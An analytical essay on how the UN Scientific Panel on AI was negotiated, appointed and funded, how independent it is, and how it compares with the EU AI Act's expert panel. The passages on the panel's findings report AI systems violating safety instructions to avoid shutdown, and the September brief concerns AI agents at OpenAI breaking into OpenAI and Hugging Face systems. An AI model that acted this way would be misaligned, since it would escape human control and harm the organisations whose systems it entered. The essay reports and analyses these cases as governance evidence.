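The bloc is less united than one would expect from these numbers. When the Assembly voted on the UN panel's members in February 2026, Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote. The United Nations reported that Paraguay voted against the list and Tunisia abstained, although both belong to the group. Its members would probably agree on a sentence about access to computing power, but they might well split on one about open-weight models, which some build and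 others only download.

Morse and colleagues address the general worry about politics by setting a high threshold for intervention. They want states to be able to intervene "on topics of broad concern" without holding up the rest of the report, and they expect governments that have had this chance to publicise and use the result. A state that loses can add its footnote, much as a country can sign a treaty with a reservation about one paragraph. This works well against a single obstinate government but less well against a coalition of 27, which is large enough to meet the threshold.

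Their precedents have the same limitation. The 36-state council of the International Civil Aviation Organization appoints its technical commission, and the 35-state board of the International Atomic Energy Agency approves changes to safety standards. But a safety standard is a rule, and governments are entitled to choose their rules. Whether open-weight models make misuse harder to prevent is a question of fact, and the answer does not depend on how many states agree with it. The council could perhaps limit itself to amendments about emphasis and context, though that limit proved hard to keep in the Berlin climate summary.

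The council's power over appointments might cause as much trouble as its power over the text. Rahimi-Midani (2025), in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger*, quotes Iran's position that the choice of experts "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States", and warns that political bargaining could override merit. The Oxford design would give states some of the control Iran wants. If the two-thirds rule also applied to the list of experts, 14 states could reject the list and ask for names they preferred.

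### Two reports instead of one

Pouget and colleagues wrote in August 2024, before the UN had agreed to create a panel. They considered three kinds of assessment:

- a UN report written by scientists with little involvement from states;
- a UN report with states closely involved, on the model of the climate panel;
- a report on advanced AI by independent scientists, hosted outside the UN.

They recommended the second and third together. The UN would publish an assessment every few years on the whole range of subjects that governments care about. Another organisation would take over the report that Bengio had begun for the UK and publish it annually, with a narrow focus on the risks of the most advanced systems.

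They argued against the first option because it would waste the UN's main advantage, its ability to bring nearly every government into a negotiation, and might still dilute the treatment of the risks. But if one organisation ran both kinds of report, the political one would probably slow down the technical one.

*How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an autumn 2024 article on the OECD's AI policy site, defends the same division for additional reasons. One is that security and jobs affect national interests so closely that they can stall a global discussion, while regional legal systems may handle copyright better than any worldwide report. Another is that companies control much of the evidence. They produced 51 of the most notable AI models in 2023, compared with 15 from universities. The article suggests that national AI safety institutes could pass on what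 companies know.

The article also sets a modest goal for the slower, political process. Experts' estimates of when AI will reach particular levels of performance differ by decades or even centuries, so governments could start by agreeing on what is still unknown. This would be useful because ministers would find it harder to wait for certainty after signing a statement that it is not coming soon.

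### If the two reports disagree

A government that dislikes one report could quote the other. For example, the independent report might find in its first year that users can easily remove the safeguards of open-weight models. Two years later, the UN summary might call the evidence "mixed" because several states would not accept anything stronger. A minister who opposes regulation could then cite a UN document, and most readers would not know why the two reports differ.

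Pouget and colleagues would reduce this risk through coordination. The independent report would feed into the UN's work, and the two bodies could share advisers or staff, attend each other's meetings as observers and present their findings to each other. But they warn that overly close ties could slow or compromise the independent report.

As part of their design, Morse and colleagues suggest that the UK's AI institute, which runs the AI report's secretariat, become vice-chair of the UN working group on capabilities and risks, on behalf of the network of national institutes. They think this would keep the two reports consistent and make it possible to merge them later. It would also give one government's staff a senior position in both, and China, which is not in the network, might object. Agreement between the reports would also reassure readers less if the same people had worked on both.

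Shared staff can prevent accidental contradictions, such as different definitions or cut-off dates, but not those that arise because states refused to approve a finding. In that case it is better to have both texts, since readers can compare them to see what the negotiation changed.

### Whether either design is fast enough

The article on the OECD's site calls time the biggest challenge. The climate panel took nearly a decade to launch and two more years to publish its first report, while some people in the AI industry were predicting human-level AI within three years. Pouget and colleagues accept that the UN assessment would be slow, and rely on the annual report to cover whatever changes quickly. But governments would be formally committed only to the UN assessment. With a four-year cycle, the independent scientists could have published a finding four times before states endorsed it, and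 a government looking for an excuse not to act could wait for the endorsement.

Morse and colleagues would have states approve a report every year, and they would abandon consensus to save time. For anything that cannot wait a year, the chair of a working group could publish a short report without asking the council. The schedule would be demanding for experts with full-time jobs elsewhere, and Morse and colleagues expect some to leave after a short period. They therefore want an established organisation, such as UNESCO or the International Telecommunication Union, to serve as vice-chair of each group and preserve experience when experts leave. The council would meet only three times a year, so a dispute left unsettled at one meeting could easily make the report miss the Global Dialogue.

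The UN adopted neither design in full. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provide for an annual report, written by experts in a personal capacity and presented at the Global Dialogue. They allow working groups as needed but include no council of states and no vote on the text. The two separate reports that Pouget and colleagues wanted now exist, but scientists lead both, so the UN's version is close to the option that Pouget and colleagues advised against.

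## How the UN Scientific Panel on AI was designed and appointed

Developing countries hold a large majority in the General Assembly, and at first they wanted a panel like the climate panel. In February 2025 their negotiating bloc, the Group of 77 (2025), asked for a plenary of government representatives, a bureau elected by states, and working groups of independent scientists. The August 2025 resolution, however, creates no plenary, and the panel's members elect their own chairs.

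### From the zero draft to the resolution

Costa Rica and Spain, which co-facilitated the talks, first set out states' views in the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which included a committee to select the experts. The Group of 77 wanted states to elect the bureau themselves, so on 14 March it rejected the committee as unnecessary.

The zero draft came five days later and proposed neither a selection committee nor a plenary. The International Chamber of Commerce reproduced it paragraph by paragraph with comments (ICC, 2025). The Secretary-General would have appointed 20 experts to oversee everything the panel produced, define the research areas and appoint the chairs of the working groups. The Assembly would have elected 40 advisers, in equal numbers from each UN regional group, who would only have contributed. States would therefore have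 elected two-thirds of the members, but to the committee with less power.

Companies and campaigners both saw risks in this draft. ICC wanted the panel to include scientists from the private sector, where many breakthroughs happen. ARTICLE 19's *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* (2025), which gave the views of civil society groups, asked for safeguards against "corporate capture and/or state dominance". It also asked that members keep disclosing their interests after appointment, which the final resolution requires.

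The first revision, in May, came closest to what developing countries had asked for. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* describes a body called the Plenary on AI, which would have met twice a year to discuss the panel's work and give the panel input. A committee of 20 would have appointed the panel's 40 members. States would have nominated half of this committee for the Plenary to elect, and the Secretary-General would have appointed the other half.

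Less than three weeks later, the second revision dropped both bodies. The Secretary-General would now run an open call and recommend a "closed list" of 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. In mid-June Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), a commentary from a digital rights group, reported serious concerns about whether the panel and the Global Dialogue would promote transparent AI governance based on human rights. A week later the third revision removed the word "closed" and raised the maximum number of hearings from one a year to two. It also limited each nationality to two members, barred UN employees and made disclosure of interests compulsory.

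The table shows how the main clauses changed:

| Text (2025) | Who chooses the members | Nominations by states | Regular contact with governments, apart from the Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | Secretary-General appoints 20, Assembly elects 40 | Invited for the 20, along with other nominations | None |
| First revision, 15 May | Appointment committee of 20 | States nominate half of the committee | Plenary on AI, twice a year |
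| Second revision, 4 June | Secretary-General recommends 40, Assembly appoints them | "Due consideration", along with other nominations | One hearing a year |
| Third revision, 24 June | As in the second revision | As in the second revision | Up to two hearings a year |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | As in the second revision | Not mentioned | Up to two hearings a year |
| Resolution, 26 August | As in the second revision | "Due consideration" | Up to two hearings a year |

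The fourth revision of the UN General Assembly text, which was nearly the last, dropped state nominations and replaced the limit per nationality with a limit per affiliation. One country could then have supplied many members from different universities, subject only to a general requirement of geographic balance. *Letter from the Co-Facilitators* (Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández, 2025) put this draft under a silence procedure, meaning that it would count as agreed unless a state objected by 1 p.m. the next day.

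The blog *AI governance cooperation* (2025) lists a fifth revision dated 1 August, so at least one state probably objected. The final text brought back state nominations and the nationality limit, and kept the affiliation limit.

### The dispute over a link to governments

Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, says states disagreed over how independent the panel should be from governments. His side wanted governments to have a larger role in nominating experts and a "tenuous link" through which they could give the panel administrative and governance guidance. The richer states of the Global North, he writes, "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence".

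This account comes from one side of the negotiations. "Tenuous" also understates the bloc's opening position, because a plenary of governments and a bureau elected by states would have been a substantial structure. However, both of the bloc's statements in early 2025 kept the scientists in the working groups independent. Neither specified whether the plenary would approve the panel's reports, the power that has caused the most trouble in the climate panel.

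Richer states won most of the argument about structure, while developing countries won smaller points, including the hearings and the "due consideration" clause. When the Assembly adopted the resolution, Denmark's delegate, speaking for the EU, said the bloc had consistently put the panel's scientific independence first. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility", but warned others not to mistake this for giving up its core priorities. Both statements are in the United Nations' meeting summary, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

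The two sides agreed more easily on keeping technology companies at a distance, and they also wanted to limit the role of the UN's own agencies. According to Oweke, these agencies compete for mandates and donors' money, so governments wanted them to provide only administrative and logistical support. Governments were also unwilling to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which the zero draft had named. The resolution refers only to capacities across the UN system. This made little difference in practice because, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, the office coordinates the secretariat, with members from two other UN bodies.

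Disagreement among governments also explains why the resolution is short. Oweke says they could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague text with no rules of procedure. A plenary of states writes those rules for the climate panel, but the AI panel's experts have to write their own. This probably gives them more freedom than a compromise between the two sides would have.

### The rules on membership

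Under the UN General Assembly resolution, the 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two can have the same nationality or affiliation, even from the United States and China, where much of the leading research takes place. The resolution bars UN employees from membership but allows government employees, whom the Oxford proposal would have excluded.

Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that may affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The resolution does not specify who judges whether a conflict of interest is serious, or whether the panel can remove a member over one.

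The "due consideration" clause gives governments a fairly weak right. Suppose a science ministry nominates a professor of robotics, and a linguist from the same country applies on her own. The Secretary-General has to consider the ministry's nomination, but he can recommend the linguist, both or neither, and he does not have to give a reason. On the International AI Safety Report's panel, by contrast, the government's nomination would have been enough to give the professor a seat.

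The Secretary-General also has to weigh expertise, a mix of disciplines, geographic and gender balance, and countries' levels of technological development. With so many criteria and only 40 places, he can justify many different lists of members.

### From 2,600 applicants to 40 members

The open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, so about one applicant in 65 got a seat. According to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General*, the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the candidates. UN staff could not join the panel but had a large part in choosing its members. The review by UN bodies served much the same purpose as the selection committee that the developing countries had rejected in March 2025.

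The Secretary-General's list had 19 women and 21 men, from all five UN regions. He announced it on 4 February 2026 (Lennon, 2026, *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres*), and the Assembly voted on 12 February. Governments had eight days to examine the 40 names, and they voted on the list as a whole.

### The objections of the United States and Ukraine

Of the UN's 193 members, 117 voted in favour, two (the United States and Paraguay) voted against, and two (Tunisia and Ukraine) abstained. The other 72 did not record a vote.

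The United States objected to both the panel and the Global Dialogue, which it called a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Its delegate urged the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and to stop trying to regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact* quotes the American counsellor, Lauren Lovelace, who said the United States would not "cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and criticised "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel.

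The complaint about overreach is hard to apply to the panel itself, which can't make rules or prescribe policy. It also came late, after the Assembly had adopted the AI resolution without a vote in August 2025. The United States could have called for a vote on that resolution, as it did at the same meeting for a text on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states. It was the only country to vote against that text.

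The complaint about transparency is stronger, because the resolution required the UN to publish the criteria for its open call but not its reasons for choosing one applicant over another. However, the selection did not disadvantage the United States. The panel includes two American professors, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, the most members any country can have. China also has two members, Song Haitao and Wang Jian.

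Ukraine supported the panel but objected to one member, Andrei Neznamov, a specialist in AI regulation and ethics whom Russia had nominated. According to the United Nations, Ukraine's delegate said that Neznamov had close links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, and that this raised serious concerns about a conflict of interest. The resolution contains no procedure for challenging a single candidate, so Ukraine could only accept all 40 candidates, reject them all or abstain.

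Several states defended the panel, though none answered every American point. Spain's delegate, who also spoke for Costa Rica, argued that AI makes countries dependent on one another and needs rules "that no State can build by itself". Mexico's delegate praised the "diligence" of the selection process and regretted the vote on the list. The Group of 77 (2026) supported the Secretary-General's recommendation and recognised his efforts to include experts from many regions. A year earlier it had wanted states to elect the bureau, so it seems to have cared more about who sat on the panel than about who chose them.

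Others used the occasion to tell the new members what they expected. China wanted capacity-building to be a "core issue", while the EU and 15 other countries stressed scientific excellence and independence. The British delegate asked the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish these procedures. The resolution had left all of this open.

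### What governments can do after the appointment

Once the Assembly appoints the members, governments have no formal say over what the panel writes. The resolution does not provide for states to review drafts, and the UN says the panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". Governments have four other ways to take part.

The first is the hearings, at which the Co-Chairs report to the Assembly and listen to states' views up to twice a year.

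Governments can also discuss the annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days that is open to companies, researchers and civil society. The UN launched the Dialogue in September 2025 and scheduled the first full session for Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. The second is due in New York in 2027. The resolution asks governments at the Dialogue only to hear the panel's findings, not to accept or endorse them.

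States disagreed about how much the Dialogue should produce. The Group of 77 wanted policy recommendations and shared frameworks. The first revision of the resolution provided for a declaration on AI governance for the Assembly to adopt. The second replaced this with a chapter in the review of the Global Digital Compact, the third with a separate resolution, and the fourth with another declaration. In the end, states settled for having the co-chairs of the 2027 session lead consultations to agree on "common understandings". The panel's evidence is most likely to enter a negotiation during these consultations.

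Funding is the third way governments can influence the panel. The Secretary-General has to support the panel within existing resources, so anything beyond that depends on voluntary contributions from states, companies, foundations and other donors. These contributions have to be public, a condition that first appeared in the third revision of the UN General Assembly's draft resolution, after the developing countries had asked for transparent funding. Governments that dislike the panel can decline to pay, while supporters can pay for travel or host a meeting, as Spain offered to do on the day of the vote. The panel met in Madrid that April.

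Finally, the Assembly can change or end the arrangement. At the review of the Global Digital Compact during its 82nd session, due in 2027, it "may" consider and decide on the continuation of the panel's terms of reference. Earlier drafts, including the UN General Assembly's second revision, said that the panel "shall be reviewed". The later wording makes a review optional but adds that the Assembly may decide whether the terms continue.

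The resolution sets no end date for the panel, so it would presumably continue if the Assembly did nothing. The current members' terms run until 11 February 2029, well past the review. The review is governments' strongest power over the panel, and the vote of February 2026 suggests that no single state could use it alone. Developing countries are numerous enough to propose a plenary again if they are unhappy with the first reports. Richer states would probably resist, as they did in 2025, and a panel that had to defend its existence might publish more cautiously.

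### What states asked for at the first hearing

The Co-Chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, appeared before the Assembly on 19 June 2026. UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), a machine-made record with some errors, shows that four groups of states, 30 individual countries and the Holy See spoke, but the United States did not. Groups had five minutes each and countries three before the microphone switched off, and Algeria's delegate ran out of time after the first of two planned questions.

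Developing countries mostly wanted the panel to deal with the gap between countries that have AI and those that do not. Uganda asked how the panel would use local datasets and expertise from Africa. Bangladesh worried about jobs in clothing factories and outsourced office work. Nepal asked how the panel could support policies that move computing infrastructure to renewable energy. India asked for as much attention to AI's benefits as to its risks, while France told the panel not to be afraid to sound the alarm.

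States also disagreed about whether the panel should give advice. The Group of 77 and China asked if the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations". India and Switzerland said policy was not the panel's job. Bengio agreed, saying the panel makes no recommendations because it would otherwise be "very quickly politicized", and that choices based on countries' values belong in the Global Dialogue. About an hour later, China's delegate said he hoped the report's recommendations would be practical, and the Philippines asked for some aimed at developing countries. Some governments evidently want recommendations from the panel, even though the resolution they agreed to does not allow them.

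The EU and the UK concentrated on procedure. Both asked how the panel handled disagreements. Bengio replied that no member could veto the majority's view, but that a member who disagreed could have this stated at the end of the report. The EU also proposed subjects, including the environment and the effects of AI on children, for thematic briefs, which are short reports the panel can issue between its annual ones. Ressa said the panel had already discussed briefs on the environment and child safety, so the EU may only have strengthened an existing plan on these two subjects.

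The Co-Chairs did not have time to answer every question. The UK asked whether the panel would publish its methodology, much as it had urged in February, and the United Arab Emirates asked whether the report covered people with disabilities. Neither received an answer at the meeting, although the Assembly's President had invited written questions and said the panel would report back on them.

The timing also limited what states could achieve, because the panel was due to publish its preliminary report on 1 July, 12 days after the hearing. Their requests could influence later work much more than that report. South Korea asked to see the report before the Dialogue so that delegations could prepare, and publication on 1 July would give them five days. A nominee to the International AI Safety Report can comment on a draft while the writers are still changing it. Any of the 193 UN member states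 can question the panel's Co-Chairs in public, but the resolution gives none of them a right to see the draft first.

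## What the UN Scientific Panel on AI has published and how independent it is

The UN Scientific Panel on AI published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, 120 days after the panel's 40 members first met. A thematic brief followed in September. Governments had no formal role in either text, so most of the debate about the panel's independence has been about its funding, its members' interests and its use of evidence from AI companies.

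### How 40 people wrote a report in four months

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes its method in one short paragraph. Members held a three-day plenary in person and more than 60 meetings online, or about one every two days. The plenary was presumably the April meeting in Madrid that the panel was preparing for when *Putting humans at the centre* (Lennon and Mohamed, 2026) reported on its work. The preliminary report has 58 pages and 386 references. Co-chair Maria Ressa said at the launch that the writing took "about a month and a half" (automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General to introduce the preliminary report*). The interim edition of the International AI Safety Report took about six months.

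The panel probably divided the work by subject, since Ressa referred to a working group at the launch and the findings fall into seven domains. The paragraph on method does not mention working groups, and no chapter lists its authors. A finance ministry that doubts the chapter on the economy cannot tell which of the 40 members wrote it, or whether an economist was among those who did.

The report also names no outside reviewers. It calls itself a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts", which suggests that most of the consultation was still to come. It also contains some small mistakes. The executive summary states that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but the chapter on the economy gives roughly 60%, for the United States only and compared with 1940. A box on cybersecurity describes a 1,000% rise in the number of security flaws fixed each month in the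 Firefox browser, but the numbers beside it, from 20 or 30 a month to 423, give a rise of at least 1,300%. Neither mistake affects a main finding, but an outside reader would probably have caught both.

According to the disclaimer, the text represents "a broad consensus" and no member has to endorse every point. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" (presumably meaning "unanimous"). Ressa went further at the launch and called the contents "the minimum we all agree on". The disclaimer is safer to rely on, since it would be unnecessary if all 40 members agreed with everything. The preliminary report contains no dissenting statement of the kind Bengio had described to the General Assembly in June, either because nobody asked for one or because the panel had not yet set up a way to record it.

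### Whether governments or UN staff shaped the text

There is no sign that a government saw or changed a draft. The panel writes that it "exercised full discretion" over the content, and its account of the process does not mention comments from governments. At the launch, Secretary-General António Guterres said every government was being sent the assessment that morning, the same day as the public. The members are UN "experts on mission", a legal status for people who work for the UN without being staff. In that role, each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government. A member could still have discussed a paragraph with a ministry at home without leaving a public record.

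UN staff were much more directly involved in the text. Three people from the United Nations University helped edit and draft it. According to a footnote on the last page, they answer to the panel on content and to the university only on administrative matters. The secretariat also included nine rapporteurs from five UN bodies, among them UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union and the human rights office. The footnote does not cover the rapporteurs, and the report does not explain what they did.

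The UN said in its FAQ before the report came out, and again in September, that the secretariat does not direct the science and that the UN does not review or approve the findings. This largely settles whether governments could filter the panel's findings as they do in the climate panel, a question critics raised in July. It is less convincing about the staff's role, because governments had wanted UN agencies to provide only administrative and logistical help, but the UN says the secretariat also gives "other substantive support as requested by the Panel".

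The report suggests that a Global Fund on AI, which Guterres had proposed, "may help" to finance AI development in countries that lack the means. It also calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between AI developers, governments and scientists. The members may have reached both views on their own, but readers can reasonably be suspicious when a report produced with the help of UN staff favours the UN's own proposals.

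Both passages also come close to policy advice, which the panel's mandate excludes. So does the statement that the "most urgent governance shift required" is from moderating content to regulating the systems that spread it. Ressa called this the report's "strongest directional claim". At the launch, a journalist asked whether the ban on recommendations was a mistake. Bengio replied that truth gets distorted when it mixes with people's preferences, and gave the political wrangling over the climate panel's summary as an example. The report mostly keeps facts separate from preferences, but these three passages are questionable under the panel's mandate.

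### The findings on risk and the Geneva dialogue

The report's central warning is that AI capabilities are improving faster than anyone's ability to measure, control or govern them. The panel finds that no reliable method exists for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that in laboratory tests some systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Criminals already use AI in cyberattacks, and AI-generated sexual abuse images are spreading. Chatbots that flatter and agree with their users have been linked to deaths. The panel also considers the concentration of AI a risk, because the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15%. AI is lowering the expertise needed for biological attacks, but the panel considers the extent of this danger poorly understood.

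The panel was due to present these findings at the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and the United Nations expected more than 30 of the 40 members to attend. The panel's *Preliminary Report* page offered the executive summary in all six official UN languages but the full text only in English and French, so an official who worked in Arabic or Spanish could read the warnings but not the evidence for them. No government had to accept or reject the report at the Dialogue.

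The Dialogue may affect the panel more than the report affected the Dialogue. The panel has promised to take the Dialogue's outcomes into account and "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". This gives governments some say over what the panel studies, but not over its conclusions. The next annual report is due for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

### Criticism of the evidence and priorities

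One week after the report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel was asking the public for trust it had not yet earned. They work at Umeå University in Sweden. They do not oppose the panel itself, and Virginia Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it. They say they have no evidence that any outside interest has captured the panel.

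One of their complaints is that the report smooths over disagreement, although the panel's job includes documenting it. This is only partly fair, because the report shows plenty of disagreement between published studies. Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy differ by a factor of about ten. American data show a relative fall in employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI, while Danish data show almost no effect. A separate section lists subjects on which the panel cannot draw confident conclusions.

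The report leaves out disagreement among the panel's members. If ten of them thought the warning about "catastrophic outcomes" was too strong, a minister reading the report would have no way to know. It also has no common scale for how sure the panel is of each finding, so a well-established result and a plausible worry can look much the same.

Tucker and colleagues also object that the panel criticises AI companies for testing their own products, then relies on the companies' evidence. The box on cybersecurity supports their objection. It describes the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model using pages from Anthropic and from Mozilla, which had used the model to find flaws in Firefox. The panel may have had little else to go on, because Anthropic had restricted access to the model. But it could have said in the text that the results came from the model's developer and one of its users, instead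 of leaving readers to look up the numbered references.

The same complaint is weaker against the report's figures on the pace of progress. The estimate that the length of tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models but does not sell them. Many of the benchmark results come from Epoch AI, another research group. Tucker and colleagues call such evidence "developer-adjacent", a term too vague to explain what is wrong with it.

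The panel also repeatedly cites the International AI Safety Report, which panel member Bengio chairs, and takes from it the idea of an "evidence dilemma". The two reports can reasonably share evidence, but a government should not count them as two independent opinions when they agree.

Critics fault the panel for opposing reasons. Tucker and colleagues think it gives too much attention to frontier AI and catastrophic risk and too little to the harms of existing systems. Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* argues that Bengio's concern with existential risk shows even in the report's definition of AI. The Manushya Foundation, a campaign group, instead complains that the panel was so neutral that it produced a "citation collage" without conviction.

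The charge of neglect is exaggerated, because the seven domains include schools, farming, jobs, human rights and children, and the report covers several subjects that the 2026 International AI Safety Report dropped. But Tucker and colleagues are right that the panel has not explained how it chose and ranked its subjects, so readers cannot tell whether a risk is prominent because the evidence is strong or because an influential member works on it.

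### The September brief: quicker, with less checking

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026. The brief examines an incident in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the panel's page *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the activity took place between May and July, so the brief came out about two months after it ended.

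The brief's main benefit was its timing. The preliminary report only covered data up to May, and the next annual report would have reached governments a year after the incident began. The brief came out while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. Two days later, Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI and international security. A diplomat preparing for that meeting could read an assessment by scientists from 37 countries instead of relying on the companies' own accounts.

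The brief also drew on a wider range of evidence than the box on cybersecurity. The panel used disclosures by both companies, an independent investigation by METR and other research. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control was. It reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments might consider, but did not recommend measures.

The brief was checked less thoroughly. The panel released it as an "advance unedited version", and neither its web page nor its press release mentions outside reviewers. The press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), presents the findings as those of the whole panel but does not explain how 40 people agreed on them. It was clearly written in a hurry, since a quotation from one member, Qinghua Lu, includes nearly the same sentence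 twice.

The panel has promised to post corrected versions at the same link and list the earlier ones below. This is a sensible substitute for some of the missing review, because anyone can compare the versions. It works less well for busy readers, since an official who downloaded the brief in September may still quote a passage after the panel has corrected it.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object to both the choice of incident and the panel's explanation of it. In their view, the brief treats a familiar failure of security and corporate oversight as a mystery about how AI models behave. They would have put more weight on making companies legally liable. They also think the brief describes the agents too much like people, for example by comparing the agents' reasoning to a pattern from human psychology.

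The panel had anticipated some of this criticism. The brief explains that words such as "cheat" and "try" are shorthand for observable behaviour and do not imply a humanlike mind. It also discusses liability and why courts might find it hard to apply to advanced AI. The press release describes the "immediate lesson" as a failure of basic cybersecurity but treats the agents' goals as the more serious concern. The dispute is therefore mostly about emphasis, and outside comments before publication might have shown the panel where readers would object.

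The choice of subject is harder to defend without a published method. In July the panel had listed possible subjects for briefs, including the effectiveness of governance instruments and two the EU had requested, the environment and child safety. The list was not exhaustive, and a serious incident is a good reason to change plans. The choice also shows that governments do not control the panel's agenda. But the first brief covered a subject on which Bengio has long campaigned, and the panel has not published its reasons for covering it before the others.

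### Donors and members' interests

The preliminary report thanks four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund. The secretariat writes that the panel could not have done its work without them. The report does not state the amounts, any conditions, or which donors gave money and which gave help in kind. A list of names may satisfy a narrow reading of the resolution's rule that contributions be public, but it does not show whether the four gave similar sums or one paid for nearly everything. If one did, the panel would have good reason to worry about annoying that donor.

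Four of the 40 members come from the three donor countries, two of them from Germany. They serve in a personal capacity, and nothing suggests that the donations affected their appointment or their work. Tucker and colleagues find it awkward, though, that a panel so worried about the concentration of AI depends on three rich governments and a fund "rooted in technology-sector wealth". (Tech Policy Press, which published their criticism, has also received money from the Omidyar Network, as an editor's note discloses.)

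The UN's July press release described the members as independent of "any government, company or institution". The UN's FAQ says that some members come from the private sector. Both can be true if "independent" means that nobody instructs the members. A member who serves in a personal capacity can still own shares in a company or draw a salary from one. The report lists each member's name and country but not their employer.

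The resolution makes members disclose their interests, but the public cannot see what they disclosed, at least in the report. Tucker and colleagues compare three other bodies:

| Body | How it handles experts' interests |
|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Publishes individual declarations in a searchable database |
| World Health Organization | Discloses members' interests before meetings and reports |
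| Climate panel | Keeps declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them |

They recommend that the AI panel publish the declarations in full. Even the climate panel's weaker system would be an improvement if nobody is now responsible for reviewing them. For example, a member who advises a chip company could stay out of the drafting on chip supply but still contribute to the chapter on schools.

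The dispute sharpened on 25 September, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it had assessed. The article's headline names OpenAI and Anthropic and claims that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

The panel's preliminary report names the panel's own donors but does not list members' grants, investments or outside posts, so readers cannot use it to check the alleged ties. The word "conflicts" is also ambiguous. The UN may have confirmed only that some members had declared interests, which is normal in a group of specialists, or it may have admitted that nobody had managed those interests properly, which would be much more serious. The UN's statement that it does not review or approve the findings concerns control by the UN, not influence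 from donors.

### Which criticisms still stand

In July Tucker and colleagues made five proposals. They addressed the first three to the panel and the other two to governments and the UN Secretariat. By the autumn of 2026 the panel and the UN had partly met some of them:

| Proposal | What the panel and the UN have done |
|---|---|
| Publish a method for weighing evidence, choosing subjects and settling disagreements | Bengio explained in June that the majority decides, but the two publications set out no full method |
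| Publish records of how the panel reached its conclusions | The report gives only the number and type of meetings |
| Show disagreement and rate the strength of evidence | The report compares conflicting studies, and the brief notes that experts disagree about the risk of extinction, but neither shows how the members divided |
| Publish interests and donations, and set up a committee on conflicts | Members must disclose their interests, and the report names donors without amounts |
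| Pool the funding and separate the science from the secretariat | The drafting staff answer to the panel on content, but the UN's digital office still coordinates the secretariat |

The July report already described the drafting staff's reporting line, so the critics gave the UN too little credit on the last point. However, that reporting line protects only three posts, and the official who coordinates the secretariat is also the UN's envoy for digital technology and has his own policies to promote.

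Published rules of procedure would address several of these complaints. At the end of September, the main menu of the panel's website listed publications, members, a timeline, an FAQ and resources, but not rules or declarations of interests. It is unclear whether the panel had adopted or published either by December 2026.

Oweke notes that the climate and biodiversity panels' rules of procedure also cover conflicts of interest. The AI panel writes its own rules, so its members have to decide how to handle their own conflicts. They would do best to settle this before drafting begins on the 2027 report, because declarations of interest are most useful while the panel is still deciding who writes which chapter.

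## The European Union's scientific panel, whose warnings have legal effect

The UN Scientific Panel on AI could write a brief about the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face, but it could not make OpenAI answer questions. The European Commission can demand information from AI developers under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Article 68 of the Act provides for a panel of independent experts to help the Commission. The panel mainly advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It is only loosely a scientific assessment body, because it does not survey research for policymakers in general. But if a majority of its members formally warn the AI Office about a model, the Office must decide within two weeks whether to act.

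### Sixty experts and a quota for each country

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits the panel to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. The Commission should choose at least one and no more than three nationals of each EU member state and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The minimum holds only if a qualified person from the country applies and the panel can still cover the subjects it needs. The 30 countries must together supply at least four-fifths of the experts, or 48 on a full panel.

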